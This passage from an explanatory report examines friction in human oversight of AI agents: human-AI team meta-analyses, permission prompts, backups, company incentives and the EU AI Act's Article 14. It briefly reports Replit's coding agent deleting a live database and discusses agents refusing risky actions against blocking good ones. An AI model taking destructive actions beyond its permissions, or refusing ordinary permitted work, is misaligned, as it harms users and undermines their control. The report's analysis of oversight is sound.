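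A check can also lead people to reject good advice. In the invented test of 100 questions, a warning reduced overreliance but lowered the user's score. Research comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together suggests when this is most likely.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

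The result depended heavily on which of the two was better. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by an average of 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. One experiment they cite, which used the same design for different tasks, shows both patterns:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
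| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On the hotel reviews, people would have scored 73 percent by copying the AI every time. They scored lower, so when they overrode it, they must have replaced more right answers than wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are better at judging when to trust the AI's answer.

These experiments mostly predate modern language models, but newer evidence shows the same pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35 standard deviations.

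The new analysis hardly overlaps with the old one, which makes the pattern more convincing. But the researchers themselves checked only small samples of the agents' work, and results vary widely between experiments. The 171 results may also come from unusual studies, since most experiments don't test the AI alone.

A laptop owner judging terminal commands is probably more like the people judging hotel reviews than like those classifying birds. A prompt that makes the owner refuse more often, without helping them tell good commands from bad, is likely to block many good commands for each bad one.

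We can learn little about attacks from these averages, though, because the experiments usually count each mistake equally. The AI also isn't necessarily better at the part of the decision that depends on the owner. It may know which command to run without knowing which photographs matter most to them.

Splitting the task between a person and the AI may therefore work better than having the person review all of the AI's work. For example, an agent could write the command while the owner decides which folder it may access. In the 2026 analysis, splitting tasks between people and AI was associated with better results, although this doesn't show that the split caused them.

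### Who benefits and who leaves

Friction helps some people more than others. In the meal experiment, people who enjoy effortful thinking gained more from it on the harder part of the task. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes a study of 1,000 students in which willingness to think hard affected how they dealt with ChatGPT's answers more than wanting to know whether a particular claim was accurate did.

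The same article describes research showing that experienced people sometimes distrust AI too much. A step designed to make a novice more sceptical may therefore make an expert reject even more good advice. The same amount of friction for everyone will probably be too much for some users and too little for others.

People can also respond to friction by no longer using the system. Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist interviewed for the article, expects professionals in medicine or law to be more willing to accept friction, but says that consumers "typically abandon systems that impose cognitive demands". Riva gives no figures, and the meal experiment found no clear drop in people's wish to use the slower designs. But participants in a short paid experiment can't switch to a competitor, and many Claude Code users have turned off their permission prompts.

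Friction may make users less safe if it drives them to a product with fewer protections. According to Wang and colleagues, the coding agent Aider had no sandbox, while Codex ran in a sandbox without internet access. They describe the first approach as smooth but prone to accidents, and the second as safe but obstructive.

### Actions that nobody can undo

Friction is easiest to justify for irreversible actions. If the laptop owner turns down a harmless program, they lose a few minutes and can install it tomorrow, but removing a malicious program won't bring back stolen money.

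Suppose installing a tool is worth $10 more to a Mac owner than using the built-in storage settings, and a malicious tool would cost the owner $2,000. The owner should decline the tool whenever the chance of harm is more than about 0.5 percent. An assistant whose installation commands are safe 99 times out of 100 therefore isn't reliable enough to follow without checking, although the same record would be excellent for recipes.

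For the most dangerous actions, asking may not be the best response either. Among the riskiest 2 percent in the earlier example, the average loss is 4 percent of $2,000, or $80 per action. A prompt saves only $13.60, because people still approve most of the harmful actions. The agent could prevent the whole loss by refusing all of these actions and using a safer method instead. On these numbers, refusing is better than asking unless a harmless action is worth at least $69 more than the safer alternative.

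Another option is to make the action reversible. In the same example, the average loss per action is $2. A backup that recovered 90% of the losses would save $1.80 per action, compared with $0.24 for a prompt on every action. The backup would also work even if the owner wasn't paying attention, though it would cost something to run.

A backup can restore a deleted folder, but it can't undo the theft of a password or take back a payment or private message that the agent has sent. Prompts are more useful in these cases, provided the software can recognise them.

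Limits on what an agent can access don't depend on anyone's attention. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database. Wang and colleagues attribute this to settings that let the agent change live data during development work. A narrower limit could have stopped the deletion even if nobody noticed a dangerous request.

### Who pays

The company that decides how much friction to add doesn't face the same losses as its users. It gets complaints and loses customers if a prompt annoys people, but if malware gets through because there was no prompt, most of the loss falls on the user and on anyone whose data the malware takes.

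Suppose a user pays $240 a year for an agent that takes 1,000 actions, and the targeted prompts save that user $269, as in the table. If the prompts lead one customer in 100 to cancel, the company loses an average of $2.40 per customer. It may drop the prompts to avoid that loss, even though they save the customer more than 100 times as much. Customers are unlikely to notice the difference, because most won't know when a prompt has prevented harm.

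Companies do have some reason to prevent harm. A well-known accident can damage their reputation, and a court may hold them responsible, as a tribunal did with Air Canada over its chatbot's false information. But both consequences are uncertain and may come long after the company decides to remove a prompt.

The opposite problem is that some warnings, such as a line stating that AI can make mistakes, cost the company almost nothing but take up users' attention. *The security cost of cheap user interaction* discusses taxing the use of people's attention as one way to correct this. A tax alone could also discourage useful warnings, so the company would need to bear some of the losses from harmful actions too.

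An employer that manages its staff's computers is in a better position to weigh the time spent on security prompts against the damage from malware, because it pays for that time and for much of the damage. But it may give too little weight to harm to customers or other outsiders.

Warnings can also shift blame from a company to its users. If the laptop owner clicks "allow" on a harmful installation, the company has a record that the owner agreed to it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a situation in which a person takes the blame for a failure in an automated system they had little control over. The term compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, except that the person protects the technology.

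If a prompt clearly explains the danger and offers a reasonable alternative, the user fairly bears some responsibility for going ahead. This is much less fair if the prompt shows a command the user can't understand, or comes after hundreds of similar requests. Most professional testers approved an obviously dangerous command, so a beginner's approval of a less obvious one is poor evidence of an informed choice.

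A similar question may arise when a company breaks rules on human oversight. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that if an AI system causes harm, it will matter how closely the person overseeing it followed the instructions.

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems allow people to oversee them effectively. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people assigned to do this must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias.

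The main duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures to be carried out by the deployer, the organisation that uses it. A bank that uses AI to assess loans would be a deployer, but someone asking a chatbot for help at home would not, because the Act's definition excludes personal, non-professional use.

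A provider could make people aware of automation bias without making them any better at catching errors. The banners about flattery made people trust a chatbot less without clearly changing what they concluded, and the word "Verify" made no difference in Skitka's flight simulator. Article 14's broader requirement that oversight be effective demands more than awareness, but it doesn't specify how many errors a person must catch.

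For some systems that identify people from a distance, such as by their faces, Article 14 requires two competent people to confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. Because the checks are separate, this may work better than pairing people did in Skitka's experiment, where pairs did no better than individuals.

Article 14 did not yet apply in early December 2026. The EU had planned to apply it to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, but it postponed the rules in a law that, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), took effect on 27 July. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

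| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay came partly because the technical standards meant to help companies comply were late. By October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covered how providers manage quality.

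The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists high-risk uses such as tools for hiring, marking exams and deciding on loans, but not ordinary help with a computer. A general-purpose assistant, however, can help with a full disk and also do some of the listed tasks. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released in May, would classify such a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the company's marketing promoted them.

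On that reading, Article 14 could apply to some general-purpose assistants. However, the guidelines are a draft, and even a final version would not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. If an assistant counted as high-risk because people could use it for hiring, it is also unclear whether its provider would have to do anything about the terminal commands it suggests.

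Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, already applies to part of ChatGPT. On 31 August 2026 the EU added ChatGPT to the services that face stricter rules because of their size, The Straits Times' *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026) reported. OpenAI has four months to comply, and must assess and reduce risks that include illegal content and threats to users' well-being. But Stan (2026) explains in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that the decision covers ChatGPT's search function and not its conversation. The rules may therefore cover a malicious page that ChatGPT finds on the web, but they probably don't cover a harmful command that it writes without searching.
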